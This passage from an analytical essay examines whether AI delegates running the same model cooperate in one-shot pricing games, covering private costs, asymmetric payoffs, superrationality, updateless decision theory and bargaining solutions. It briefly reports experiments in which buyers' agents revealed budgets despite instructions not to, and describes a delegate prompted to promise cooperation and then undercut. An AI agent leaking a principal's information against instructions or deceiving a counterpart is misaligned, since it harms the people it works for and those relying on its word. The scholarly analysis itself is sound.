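Suppose each shop's cost of cooperating is an independent random number between 0 and 3, with every value equally likely, and each delegate learns only its own shop's cost. Cooperation still brings the other shop 2. Economists call this a Bayesian game, in which each player knows its own situation but only the probabilities of the other's. *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) analyses contributions to a public good in the same way, with players who don't know exactly how altruistic the others are.

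Imagine that the owners choose one rule for both delegates before either knows its own cost. They could tell the delegates to cooperate whenever the cost is at most some threshold t. Each delegate then cooperates with probability t/3, and its average cost when it does so is t/2. A shop therefore expects

2 × (t/3) − (t/3) × (t/2) = 2t/3 − t²/6.

This is highest at t = 2, where it equals 2/3. Cooperating at every cost would give 1/2, and never cooperating would give 0. No rule of another shape does better, because both shops follow the same rule and are equally likely to have any given cost. For example, if the rule tells delegates to cooperate at a cost of 1.5, a shop pays 1.5 as often as it gains 2 from its rival's cooperation, so it gains on average. At a cost of 2.5, it would lose on average. The best common rule is therefore "cooperate if the cost is at most 2", although some shops would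 lose by it once they knew their costs.

Each delegate then cooperates two thirds of the time. Both cooperate with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both defect with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so their actions match five times in nine, slightly more often than two fair coin flips would. This happens even though the delegates have the same weights, instructions and rule, use no random sampling, and receive inputs that differ by one number. If they both know the rule, r is zero, because each delegate's counterpart cooperates with probability 2/3 whatever that delegate does.

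In practice, the two shops' costs may be related, for instance if both buy from the same wholesaler. Suppose the costs are identical with probability w and independent otherwise. Someone who saw only the delegates' actions over many weekends would find that each delegate's chance of cooperating was higher by exactly w when the other cooperated than when it didn't. But a delegate already knows its own cost, which tells it everything its action could reveal about the other shop's cost. It is like someone in the smoking-lesion story who already knows whether they have the lesion. A high correlation in market data would therefore not show that delegates have an evidential reason to cooperate.

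### Reading a procedure from an action

Hidden costs also make it hard to learn which procedure a counterpart uses. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its counterpart follows the common rule and a 10 per cent chance that it always undercuts. Then it sees the counterpart undercut. A rule-follower does this one time in three, so the delegate should still be 75 per cent sure that the counterpart follows the rule (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1)). If it could see that the other shop's cost was 1, it would know that the counterpart had broken the rule.

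More subtle cheating is harder to detect. A delegate that cooperates only at costs up to 1 cooperates one third of the time instead of two thirds. If an observer starts with even odds between the two thresholds, each act of cooperation doubles the odds that the delegate is honest and each defection halves them. The odds pass 20 to 1 once the delegate has cooperated five more times than it has defected, which takes an honest delegate 15 weekends on average. A delegate in a one-off deal has no record of past choices to check in this way.

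Han and colleagues had a similar difficulty inferring strategies from ten rounds of play. A player who always cooperates with a cooperator could be cooperating unconditionally, playing tit for tat (copying the opponent's last move), or repeating whatever has just worked. No method can distinguish these rules on that evidence. Most of the games Han's team recorded also did not fit any textbook rule exactly.

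### What sharing inputs would change

If the delegates tell each other their costs, both have the same two numbers, and any procedure that ignores whose cost is whose must lead them to the same action. For example, if the costs are 1 and 2.5 and the rule is "cooperate if neither cost is above 2, and otherwise defect", both delegates defect.

Matching lowers each shop's expected profit from 2/3, under the rule that uses private costs, to 4/9, and both shops cooperate only four times in nine. A shop with a low cost now undercuts whenever its rival's cost is high. Many of the mismatches under the earlier rule were worthwhile because holding its price cost the low-cost shop less than its rival gained.

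The matching rule does have an advantage if shops can lie about their costs. Under the earlier rule, a shop with a cost of 1 expects 4/3 from its rival's cooperation and pays 1 for its own. If it says its cost is 2.5 and undercuts, it still expects 4/3 and pays nothing. Under the matching rule, the same lie makes both delegates defect and leaves the shop with nothing. A shop with a high cost has no reason to understate it, since it would then have to cooperate at a loss. The delegates only need to reveal whether each cost is above 2.

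All this assumes that each delegate acts on what it has reported. A delegate that reports a low cost and then undercuts gets 2 whenever its counterpart believes the report. The counterpart therefore has to verify the procedure as well as the cost. Knowing that both run the same model isn't enough, because an owner can add "agree to hold the price, then undercut" to the prompt, and that line is also a hidden input.

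Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before they act. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that early versions could sustain cooperation in a one-off game but were brittle, because they relied on an exact match between programs. Two delegates whose prompts differed only in a shop's name would fail such a test. The paper also cites DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in which programs with private information reach efficient outcomes by disclosing it conditionally. A delegate might reveal its cost only to a counterpart that will reveal its own. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that schemes like this require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

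### Why principals may refuse or misreport

Principals often have good reasons to keep their inputs private. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal* summarises experiments in which buyers' agents revealed their budgets when sellers' agents asked, despite instructions not to. Users with high budgets paid about 10 per cent more for the same products. Revealing the budgets may not explain all of that gap, since these agents also tended to accept an offer as soon as it came within budget. But a buyer who knew of these results would not want an agent to reveal their budget.

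Sellers' agents rarely volunteer their costs. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost on average as a seller, and the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 still closed nearly 96 per cent of its sales and took a high share of the gains. This shows that a delegate can do well by concealing the number its counterpart would need to predict it. Opening high isn't lying, because an opening price isn't a statement of cost.

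Instructions are at least as sensitive as costs. An owner who asked for fairness may not want a rival's delegate to know that the rival can push harder, and an owner who asked for as much as possible would rather look fair. Reliable verification would put pressure on both owners to disclose. If rivals cooperated only with shops that proved their cost was 2 or less, every shop that could prove it would want to, so silence would suggest a high cost. A shop might still stay silent because it expects to deal with the same rival next month, or because competition law may forbid rivals from exchanging such information before they set prices.

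Delegates that can bargain may not need full disclosure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain deals with private information, and the agents captured 92.3 per cent of the available gains through offers and counteroffers. That figure fell to 66.7 per cent when later agreements counted for less, so bargaining could stand in for disclosure, but only slowly. The kettle shops can't bargain, because they post their prices without seeing each other's. If they exchanged verified costs of 1 and 2.5, they would know exactly how far apart their interests were, but they would still have to decide whose cost should count for more.

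## Why unequal payoffs break the symmetry argument

Suppose both shop owners have given their delegates the same instructions, and each delegate knows this and knows every payoff on both sides. Hofstadter's argument can still fail if one shop has more at stake than the other, because he assumed that his players would face equal payoffs as well as reason alike.

### Where the argument uses symmetry

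Players in a symmetric game can trade places without changing anything. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, define this for any number of players. For two, write u_A(x, y) for A's payoff when A does x and B does y, and u_B(x, y) for B's payoff in the same outcome. The game is symmetric if A and B have the same actions to choose from and, for every x and y,

u_A(x, y) = u_B(y, x).

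In the original kettle game, for example, a shop that keeps its price while the other undercuts it gets −1, whichever shop it is. If both players do x, the equation becomes u_A(x, x) = u_B(x, x). The players therefore get the same payoff whenever they act alike, so they must rank the matching outcomes the same way.

Hofstadter's argument relies on symmetry twice. He first expects his twenty players to notice that their positions are interchangeable and conclude that reason must give them all the same answer, which leaves only two outcomes, universal cooperation and universal defection. He then asks which outcome is better for an individual player. The answer is the same for everyone because each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect. If he had promised ten of the players more for universal defection than for universal cooperation, the twenty would have faced different problems.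 Even if they were certain to choose alike, they would have disagreed about whether to cooperate or defect.

Formal accounts of superrationality usually cover only symmetric games. Fourny points out that players agree on the best matching outcome because the game is symmetric. Tohmé and Viglizzo call an action superrationally justifiable if no player would prefer everyone to take some other action. They prove that every symmetric game has at least one such action and conclude that their analysis works only for symmetric games. *Similarity as an extension of symmetry and its application to superrationality* (2021) also starts with symmetric games, but then proposes one of several extensions to other games.

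Symmetry guarantees that a superrational solution exists, but the solution may be poor. In one of Tohmé and Viglizzo's symmetric games, two players get 1 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Superrational players who can't randomise choose alike, so they get nothing.

### Why a shared name is not enough

The symmetry argument needs more than a list of actions with the same names for both players. Tohmé and Viglizzo illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses a or b. Both get 1 if both choose b, both get 2 if the first chooses b and the second chooses a, and both get 0 otherwise. The only superrational outcome is for both to choose b, although both would do better if the second chose a.

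If we swap the names of the second player's two actions, the outcome that pays 2 becomes a matching one, and superrational players choose it. The swap doubles their payoff without changing anything about their situation, so the names affected their choice when they shouldn't have. In the kettle game, symmetry ties the names to what the actions do. Whichever shop plays "Cooperate" lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, and the equation above would no longer hold if we renamed only one shop's actions.

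Without symmetry, it may be unclear what counts as the same choice. *Similarity as an extension of symmetry* illustrates this with two space travellers, Fry and Leela, who want to meet but can't agree where. Fry gets 2 and Leela gets 1 if they meet on Pandora, the payoffs are reversed on Amazonia, and both get nothing if they miss each other. Suppose Fry flies to Pandora. If his choice was "Pandora", Leela makes the same choice by flying there too. If it was "my favourite planet", she makes the same choice by flying to Amazonia, and they miss each other.

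Economists know this game as the Battle of the Sexes, and Tohmé and Viglizzo show that it has no superrational solution. Fry would like both of them to choose Pandora, while Leela would like both to choose Amazonia. Randomising doesn't settle it. If both go to Pandora with the same probability p, Fry does best when p is 1 and Leela does best when p is 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give the two best values as 1/3 and 2/3, which are actually the worst for each player, but they are right that no single p suits both.)

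### Game 1: both gain, but one gains little

Fry and Leela disagree about which matching outcome is better, but two shops can choose differently even when they agree about that. Suppose shop A is a large chain and shop B is a small one. Keeping the usual price costs A 4 and B 1. A gains 5 if B keeps its price, and B gains 10 if A keeps its price. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| Game 1 | B's delegate cooperates | B's delegate defects |
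|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate cooperates** | 1, 9 | −4, 10 |
| **A's delegate defects** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game 1 isn't symmetric, since mutual cooperation gives A 1 and B 9. But it is a prisoner's dilemma for both shops, since each ranks the four outcomes in the usual order. Fourny considers only how payoffs rank, so 1,000 against 1 is equivalent to 2 against 1. On that view, Game 1 is the ordinary symmetric dilemma with different numbers.

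If the delegates are certain to match, each only needs to know whether its shop prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Shop A gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, and shop B gets 9 and 0, so both delegates cooperate. Mutual cooperation also meets Tohmé and Viglizzo's definition of a superrational outcome, because both shops prefer it to mutual defection. One of their examples also has unequal payoffs, with the first player getting 2 and the second getting 3 from either of the two best ways to match.

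With an imperfect link, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. An evidential reasoner cooperates if r × b > c, and each delegate has to put in its own principal's numbers:

- A's delegate cooperates if r × 5 > 4, so it needs r above 0.8.
- B's delegate cooperates if r × 10 > 1, so it needs r above 0.1.

At r = 0.5, A's delegate expects to lose 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 − 4), while B's expects to gain 4 (5 − 1). A's delegate therefore defects and B's cooperates, even though both apply the same rule with the same r and full knowledge of the payoffs.

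In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden applies the same test to each side separately. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, is the idea of cooperating in this way with agents too distant to interact with.) In the example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Each thinks that following the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice gains on average only if Bob's part of the deal is more than $2, and Bob gains only if it is less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which leaves each of them about 17 cents better off in expectation. Unequal positions therefore don't prevent a deal if one side can adjust what it gives. B's delegate can't do this in Game 1, because it can only keep its price or cut it.

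### How cooperation unravels

If the delegates simply followed their separate answers at r = 0.5, A would get 5 and B would get −1. But B's delegate knows A's payoffs and the rule that A's delegate follows, so it can think further:

1. A's delegate compares 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 with a cost of 4, and defects.
2. B's delegate can do that sum too. It now knows that A's delegate will defect whatever B's does, so its own r falls from 0.5 to zero.
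3. With r at zero, cooperating would cost B 1 and promise nothing in return, so B's delegate defects as well.

Both shops end up with 0, although mutual cooperation would have given A 1 and B 9. The small size of A's potential gain determined the outcome for both, and B loses nine times as much as A.

In a symmetric game, a delegate predicts its counterpart by doing the same calculation it does for itself. If it imagines its own calculation coming out differently, it has to imagine the other's coming out differently too. In Game 1, the calculations differ because B's delegate compares 5 with 1 and A's compares 2.5 with 4. So if B's delegate imagines that it defects after all, it has no reason to revise its view of A's calculation.

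Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives the general principle that an agent that acts only for a certain reason learns nothing from its action about agents who don't have that reason. B's delegate was going to cooperate because it could give up 1 for a fair chance of 10, a trade that isn't available to A's delegate.

The blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which discusses cooperation across a very large universe, uses the word "superrationalizing" for cases where an agent thinks it is following one policy while a different one guides its behaviour. B's delegate could easily make this mistake. It might think its policy is "cooperate with delegates like me" and expect its copy to cooperate too. But if its actual policy is "cooperate when r × b exceeds c", a copy in A's position that follows the same policy will defect.

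The unravelling happens only if B's delegate is confident that A's will defect. Suppose it assigns probability q to A's delegate defecting on the basis of this calculation, and that otherwise the link is still 0.5. Its r is then 0.5 × (1 − q), which stays above the threshold of 0.1 until q reaches 0.8. Even if it is 70 per cent sure that A's delegate will defect for this reason, it should cooperate, for an expected gain of 0.5. A low threshold therefore makes B's delegate easy to exploit as long as it has some doubt about what A's will do. Once it is sure that A's will defect, it defects too, so B avoids the loss of 1, but A gets 0 instead of 5.

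Hofstadter describes a similar slide, which he calls "reverberant doubt". Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. At first, each player thinks that obviously nobody should push. The player then suspects that one of the others might waver, notices that this suspicion is itself a kind of wavering, and realises that everyone else may be wavering too. Pushing is the better choice if each of the other nineteen independently has more than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing.

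Hofstadter's twenty players all face the same payoffs, so symmetry doesn't always prevent a slide like this. But his players have to start with a doubt about one another, whereas in Game 1 the payoff table and the value of r are enough. He also thinks that clever players are more at risk, because they see sooner what there is to fear. Cleverness puts B's delegate at risk too, since it would keep cooperating if it couldn't work out A's calculation.

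A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each player's action is the best one for it, given what that action indicates about the others. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none. The only Nash equilibrium in Game 1 is mutual defection, so mutual cooperation, with payoffs (1, 9), qualifies. The delegates could reach it if both were nearly certain of mutual cooperation and thought that if either one defected, the other would too.

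Those beliefs put r close to 1, well above the 0.8 that A's delegate needs. The theorem shows that such beliefs are coherent, but it gives no reason to think that two delegates with different payoffs would be right to hold them. It also doesn't help a pair whose r is 0.5.

### Game 2: one side loses

Now suppose B's shop is across town, so its prices hardly affect A. B's cooperation is worth only 2 to A, and everything else is as in Game 1.

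| Game 2 | B's delegate cooperates | B's delegate defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate cooperates** | −2, 9 | −4, 10 |
| **A's delegate defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A's delegate would need r to be above 4/2 = 2 to cooperate, but r is a difference between two probabilities and can't be more than 1. Even if the delegates are certain to match, A gets −2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, so a delegate that cares only about A's payoff has no reason to cooperate. There is no superrational solution either, because A and B disagree about which shared strategy is best. If both cooperate with the same probability p, A expects −2p and B expects 9p, so A wants p to be 0 and B wants it to be 1.

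Fourny presents a test, due to Halpern and Pass, that gives this result without any estimate of r. A player should reject an action if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action. If A's delegate cooperates, A gets −2 at best, and if it defects, A gets 0 at worst. A's delegate should therefore defect however the two choices are correlated, even negatively. Once B's delegate has ruled out cooperation by A's, it can get −1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so it defects. In Game 1 the test doesn't rule out cooperation by A's delegate, because A could get as much as 1 from it.

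Treutlein's theorem doesn't apply to (−2, 9) either, since that outcome is worse for A than mutual defection. The two payoffs add up to 7, compared with 0 if both defect, so a delegate that counted both principals equally would favour cooperating. But A would be worse off unless B compensated A for the loss.

The table compares the two games with the original. The last two rows show what each delegate chooses after working out what the other will do.

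| | Equal gains (original game) | Unequal gains (Game 1) | A loss for one side (Game 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs if both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 9 | −2, 9 |
| Do both prefer this to mutual defection? | Yes | Yes | No |
| r that A's delegate needs | Above 0.5 | Above 0.8 | Above 2 (impossible) |
| r that B's delegate needs | Above 0.5 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.1 |
| Choices at r = 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
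| Choices at r = 0.6 | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both defect |

More similarity can solve the problem in Game 1, for instance if the owners can raise r from 0.6 to 0.9. In Game 2, the owners would have to change the payoffs or what the delegates care about, because more similarity can't solve the problem.

### When small differences matter

No two shops have exactly equal payoffs, so an argument that needed perfect symmetry would never apply to real delegates. Oesterheld treats symmetry as a matter of degree and thinks a game in which one player gains slightly more than the others may still be symmetric enough to make the right decision obvious. It would be odd if a difference of a few dollars in one side's costs always ruined the case for cooperating.

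Unequal payoffs usually don't break the symmetry argument. If A's cost in the original kettle game rises from 1 to 1.1 and nothing else changes, A's delegate needs r above 0.55 to cooperate, while B's still needs r above 0.5. Both still cooperate if r is 0.7 and defect if r is 0.3. They act differently only if r is between 0.5 and 0.55, whereas in Game 1 the corresponding range is 0.1 to 0.8.

Inside the range, though, a small difference has a large effect. At r = 0.52 and equal costs, both delegates cooperate and each shop gets 1. With A's cost at 1.1, A's delegate defects, B's delegate works this out and defects too, and both shops get 0. A cost difference of 0.1 has lost the two shops a combined 1.9. Delegates also have to estimate r, and few could be sure it was 0.52 and not 0.57. Near a threshold, then, they can't safely ignore even a slight asymmetry.

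Large differences in payoffs can be harmless if both thresholds are far below r. Lewis's prisoners each have a thousand dollars at stake against a million, so each needs r to be above only 0.001. Tripling the cost for one prisoner raises that prisoner's threshold to 0.003, and any reasonably good replica would still suffice for both.

Each threshold is a ratio of cost to benefit, so the size of a shop's gain doesn't reliably predict what its delegate will do. Suppose A has the original payoffs and B's are ten times as large, so that cooperating costs B 10 and A's cooperation is worth 20 to it. Mutual cooperation now gives B ten times what it gives A, yet both delegates need r above 0.5 to cooperate, so they will make the same choice whatever r is. Finnveden likewise notes that units cancel when one divides a gain by a loss. Shops with equal gains can also have different thresholds. If cooperating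 costs A 9 and B's cooperation is worth 10 to it, while the corresponding figures for B are 1 and 2, both gain 1 from mutual cooperation. But A's delegate needs r above 0.9 and B's needs it above 0.5, so cooperation breaks down at r = 0.7.

Two delegates can have different thresholds even in a symmetric game if they hold different beliefs. The appendix to the blog post *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when Alice should cooperate with Bob if she isn't sure that their decisions are linked. In games like those above, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one fixed amount and raises the other player's by another, her decision doesn't depend on how likely she thinks Bob would be to cooperate without a link.

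With Hofstadter's payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing, the cost of cooperating depends on what the other player does, because defecting gains $2 if the other cooperates and $1 if the other defects. According to the *Appendix*, Alice's threshold in this game is 1/3 if she is sure that an unlinked Bob would defect, and 1/2 if she is sure that he would cooperate. At r = 0.4, a player who is sure that an unlinked partner would cooperate should therefore defect, while one who is sure that the partner would defect should cooperate, even though their payoffs are identical.

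These comparisons all hold r fixed while the payoffs change, but the payoffs are part of each delegate's input, so unequal payoffs may also lower r. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Delegates for rival shops don't share values even when their costs are equal, so in this model they would plausibly be less correlated from the start.

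Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties in a way that left both players' thresholds unchanged, and found that the numbers alone can have an effect. In Game 1, A's delegate reads a cost of 4 where its copy reads 1. The delegate needs a stronger link than its copy does, and its link may well be weaker than if the two numbers were the same.

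## Correlating on a rule instead of an action

Identical models that act differently may still be following the same rule, a complete plan that gives an action for every possible input. For example, the delegates of the two shops with private costs both followed the rule "cooperate if the cost is at most 2", and both shops could expect to gain. A defender of cooperation between copies can therefore say that copies still share a rule when their actions differ, and that a good rule leaves both principals better off.

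### Two programs that must differ

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of functional decision theory. His *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* presents a problem in which copies have to act differently to succeed. One program runs twice, with input 1 on one run and input 2 on the other. Each run answers A or B without seeing the other's answer. Each gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match.

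Dai's first version of the theory, UDT1, deals with one input at a time. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister describes a program that receives its input, works out the expected payoff of each possible output, and returns the best one. The run with input 1 therefore has to guess what the other run would do if it answered A itself. If it expects the other run to match, as Hofstadter would, it expects no payoff from either answer. If it expects the other run to differ, both answers look equally good. Either way it needs a tie-breaker, and one such as "take the first letter" makes both runs answer A, so they get nothing. The program would succeed if it happened to start with the right beliefs, for instance that the run with input 2 will answer B whatever the run with input 1 does, but UDT1 doesn't supply those beliefs.

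Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, changes the order of the steps:

1. Set the input aside.
2. List every map from inputs to outputs.
3. Work out the expected payoff if all runs follow a given map, and do this for each map.
4. Pick the best map, using a fixed order to settle ties.
5. Look up the input in that map and return the output it gives.

| Answer on input 1 | Answer on input 2 | Total payoff |
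|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two maps tie at $20. Both runs break the tie the same way, because the first four steps don't depend on the input. If they pick the map in the second row, one answers A and the other answers B. The runs never take the same action, even though they always follow the same rule.

UDT1.1 also helps when copies need to choose the same action. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees a coin land and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent may take the $10 if it expects its simulated twin to take it too. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings from observations to actions, so it always takes the $20.

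Listing every map from inputs to actions becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With two actions, two inputs give four maps, but twenty inputs give more than a million. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* calculates that the running time grows double-exponentially with the number of observations an agent receives in sequence. A delegate's prompt can be almost any text, so in practice a delegate could compare only the few rules that occur to it, and two copies would have to think of the same few rules to correlate on one.

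### When the copies want different things

Dai's two runs rank the four maps the same way, so they never disagree about which is best. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one large game, all with the same utility function. Its example is an AI working with clones of itself on an underwater construction project, where radio is unreliable. Each clone can work out the best plan for the whole project and do its own part. This works because the clones share a goal, which the delegates of rival shops do not.

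Game 2, in which mutual cooperation leaves shop A worse off, also has four maps. The inputs are "you work for A" and "you work for B".

| If you work for A | If you work for B | Payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | −2, 9 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −4, 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2, −1 |
| Defect | Defect | 0, 0 |

A's delegate prefers the third map, and B's delegate prefers the second. If each picks the map that is best for its own principal and then does its part in that map, both defect. The delegates have followed the five steps faithfully and still end up at the no-cooperation baseline.

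A shared prompt wouldn't remove the conflict. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". They word their belief identically, but their preferences are opposed because "my country" refers to a different country for each of them. Similarly, two shops can both use the prompt "Get me the most" and have opposed preferences, because "me" refers to a different shop in each case.

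### Making the choice of rule the thing that correlates

Finnveden proposes counting "decide in this way" as an action too. Each delegate can resolve to look for a joint plan that both should expect to do better by following than by simply pursuing their own principals' payoffs. Both should also be able to settle on the plan easily, for example because it divides the gains fairly. Finnveden points out that the argument for this resolution is very general and contains no details of the agent's own situation. If a large chain's delegate accepts it, a small shop's delegate may well accept it too, even if the plan then requires different things of them.

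R is the strength of this link. It is defined like r, but with "follows the plan" replacing "cooperates" and "simply undercuts" replacing "defects". R can be much higher than the strength of the corresponding link between actions. In Dai's problem, for example, the rules always match even though the actions never do.

Suppose that one side can scale its help up or down, with the cost to itself changing in proportion. Finnveden shows that a plan from which both sides expect to gain exists exactly when

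R_A × R_B × (gain to B / cost to A) × (gain to A / cost to B) > 1,

where R_A is the link as A's delegate sees it and R_B is the link as B's delegate sees it. In Game 2, A's cooperation costs A 4 and brings B 10, while B's costs B 1 and brings A 2. The two ratios are 2.5 and 2, so if both delegates see the same link, R has to be above about 0.45.

When A's delegate could only cooperate or defect, no link was strong enough to make cooperating worthwhile. Here it can scale its help by cooperating only some of the time. If B's delegate always keeps its price and A's keeps its price with probability p, A expects 2 − 4p and B expects 10p − 1. Both gain whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.5. More similarity can therefore make cooperation work in Game 2 if the delegates only have to follow the same rule, but not if they have to act alike.

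But A's delegate has to keep to the rule after it draws its random number. If the draw is "cooperate", A will get at most −2 that weekend by cooperating, and it would get at least 0 by undercutting. A delegate that reconsiders at that point will never cooperate, and a copy that foresees this will not expect it to.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses choosing a whole policy in advance and shows how badly an agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) can do by judging one action at a time. In its example, an investment agent sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher writes a message demanding $100 million, but sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. An EDT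 agent that receives the message pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. An agent whose rule is to pay expects to lose $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one whose rule is to refuse, because the agent that refuses gets the message only when there is a scandal.

It can therefore make sense to keep to a rule when tempted to break it. But in the blackmail case, the agent that makes the sacrifice also benefits from having the rule, while A's owner benefits only if B's delegate keeps to the rule too.

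### Choosing one plan out of many

Any p between 0.1 and 0.5 would leave both shops better off, so the delegates still need a way to choose one. Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Treutlein proves that agents can reach such an outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. If A's delegate and B's delegate weigh the two shops differently, they may miss gains that both shops could have had.

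One way to set the weights is to rescale each side's payoffs so that they have the same spread. Treutlein objects that this can leave some cooperators worse off than they would be without a deal, as happens in Game 2. Dividing each shop's four payoffs by their standard deviation makes A's loss from cooperating 1.79 and B's gain from it 1.99. If A's delegate maximises the rescaled total, it will therefore cooperate. B's delegate will cooperate as well, and A ends up with −2.

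Treutlein prefers to start from what each side would get without a deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the sides' gains over that baseline. For part-time cooperation in Game 2, the product is (2 − 4p) × (10p − 1). It is highest at p = 0.3, where A gets 0.8 and B gets 2. A's delegate needs R above 0.6 to follow this plan, and B's needs R above one third. The sides don't have to bargain to reach this solution. Treutlein suggests it could be a Schelling point, an option that people who can't communicate both pick because it stands out.

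The economist John Roemer approaches unequal contributors differently in *How We Cooperate* (2019). Under one of his "Kantian" rules, each contributor asks whether they would like everyone to scale their contributions up or down by the same factor, and contributions are in equilibrium if nobody would. Full cooperation in Game 2 fails this test because A would like both shops to scale down. If B always keeps its price, every p from 0.1 to 0.5 passes, since neither shop would gain if both scaled down and B is already contributing as much as it can. Roemer's test rules out plans that hurt A, but it doesn't determine how to divide the gain in this game.

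*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrationality to games that aren't symmetric. Its players predict each other correctly in every possible world, never randomise, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. The procedure finds the payoff each player can guarantee itself, removes every outcome that gives any player less, and repeats with the outcomes that are left.

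In Game 1, where mutual cooperation gives A 1 and B 9, each shop can guarantee itself 0 by undercutting. This eliminates the two outcomes in which only one shop cooperates. A can now guarantee itself 1 by cooperating, because the only remaining outcome in which it does so is (1, 9). That eliminates mutual defection, so both delegates cooperate. In Game 2, the first round of elimination leaves only (0, 0).

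The procedure leaves at most one outcome, and in some games it leaves none. Any outcome it leaves is Pareto optimal among the outcomes without randomising. It solves Game 1 for perfect predictors, but it doesn't help two delegates whose link is 0.5. It also can't find the part-time plan for Game 2.

### Three rules for Game 2

Delegates may not think of any of these solutions. They may instead use a simple rule that fits in one line of a prompt. The table applies three such rules to Game 2.

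| Rule that both delegates follow | What they do | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | Both cooperate | −2 | 9 |
| Cooperate only if every principal gains from mutual cooperation | Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Split the gain equally by side payment | Both cooperate, and B pays A 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

None of the rules specifies a shop, and one model could follow any of them consistently. Even if we know that both delegates run the same model and will follow the same rule, we can't tell from that which row they will end up in. A's owner would like the equal split best and the maximum total least, while B's owner would like the maximum total best and the cautious rule least.

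The delegates could also follow different rules. If one owner has written "do what is best overall" and the other "never leave us worse off", the model may well apply each rule for its own shop. If A's delegate maximises the total and B's avoids leaving B worse off, A gets −4 and B gets 10. If the rules are swapped, A gets 2 and B gets −1. In both cases, the shop whose delegate maximises the total ends up with a loss.

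The equal split needs a fairly strong link as well as a way to pay. Suppose B has to send the money when it posts its price, before it can see A's. A's delegate gives up 4 for a chance of 7.5, so it needs R above 0.53. B's delegate gives up 6.5 for a chance of 10, so it needs R above 0.65. If R is 0.6, B's delegate should turn down the equal split, so the fairest-looking rule isn't always one that both delegates have reason to follow. A smaller payment of about 4.9 would still leave both sides expecting a small gain.

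### Dividing the gain becomes a negotiation

Armstrong's theory relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how one agent's decision relates to another's that come true if the agents hold them. He suggests that agents could create such links by openly promising to act on them. When agents share a goal, the promise is easy to choose. Rival delegates have to agree on terms first, and each has a reason to hold out for better ones. A would like p just above 0.1, which gives A almost 1.6 and B almost nothing, while B would like p just below 0.5, which gives B almost 4 and A almost nothing. The argument began with what a copy will probably do, but it now depends on negotiation, which is impossible for the kettle delegates because they can't talk to each other.

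The best reply is that a Schelling point can replace the talks. This is plausible for two runs of one model, which were trained on the same textbooks and may treat the same solutions as obvious. But several solutions stand out. In an example with unequal dollar payments, Finnveden thinks the most natural plan gives both sides the same expected gain. Applied to part-time cooperation in Game 2 with a perfect link, the equal-gain standard gives p = 3/14 and about 1.14 for each shop. The Nash solution has p = 0.3 and gives B two and a half times as much as A.

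That disagreement would do no harm, because both plans have B's delegate keep its price every time, so B's delegate doesn't need to know which one A's delegate uses. With side payments, both standards give each shop 3.5. Delegates could also disagree about the baseline. Treutlein discusses an alternative to the Nash equilibrium in which each side's fallback is a threat chosen to improve its bargaining position. The choice of baseline makes no difference in Game 2, because undercutting is already the worst thing either shop can do to the other.

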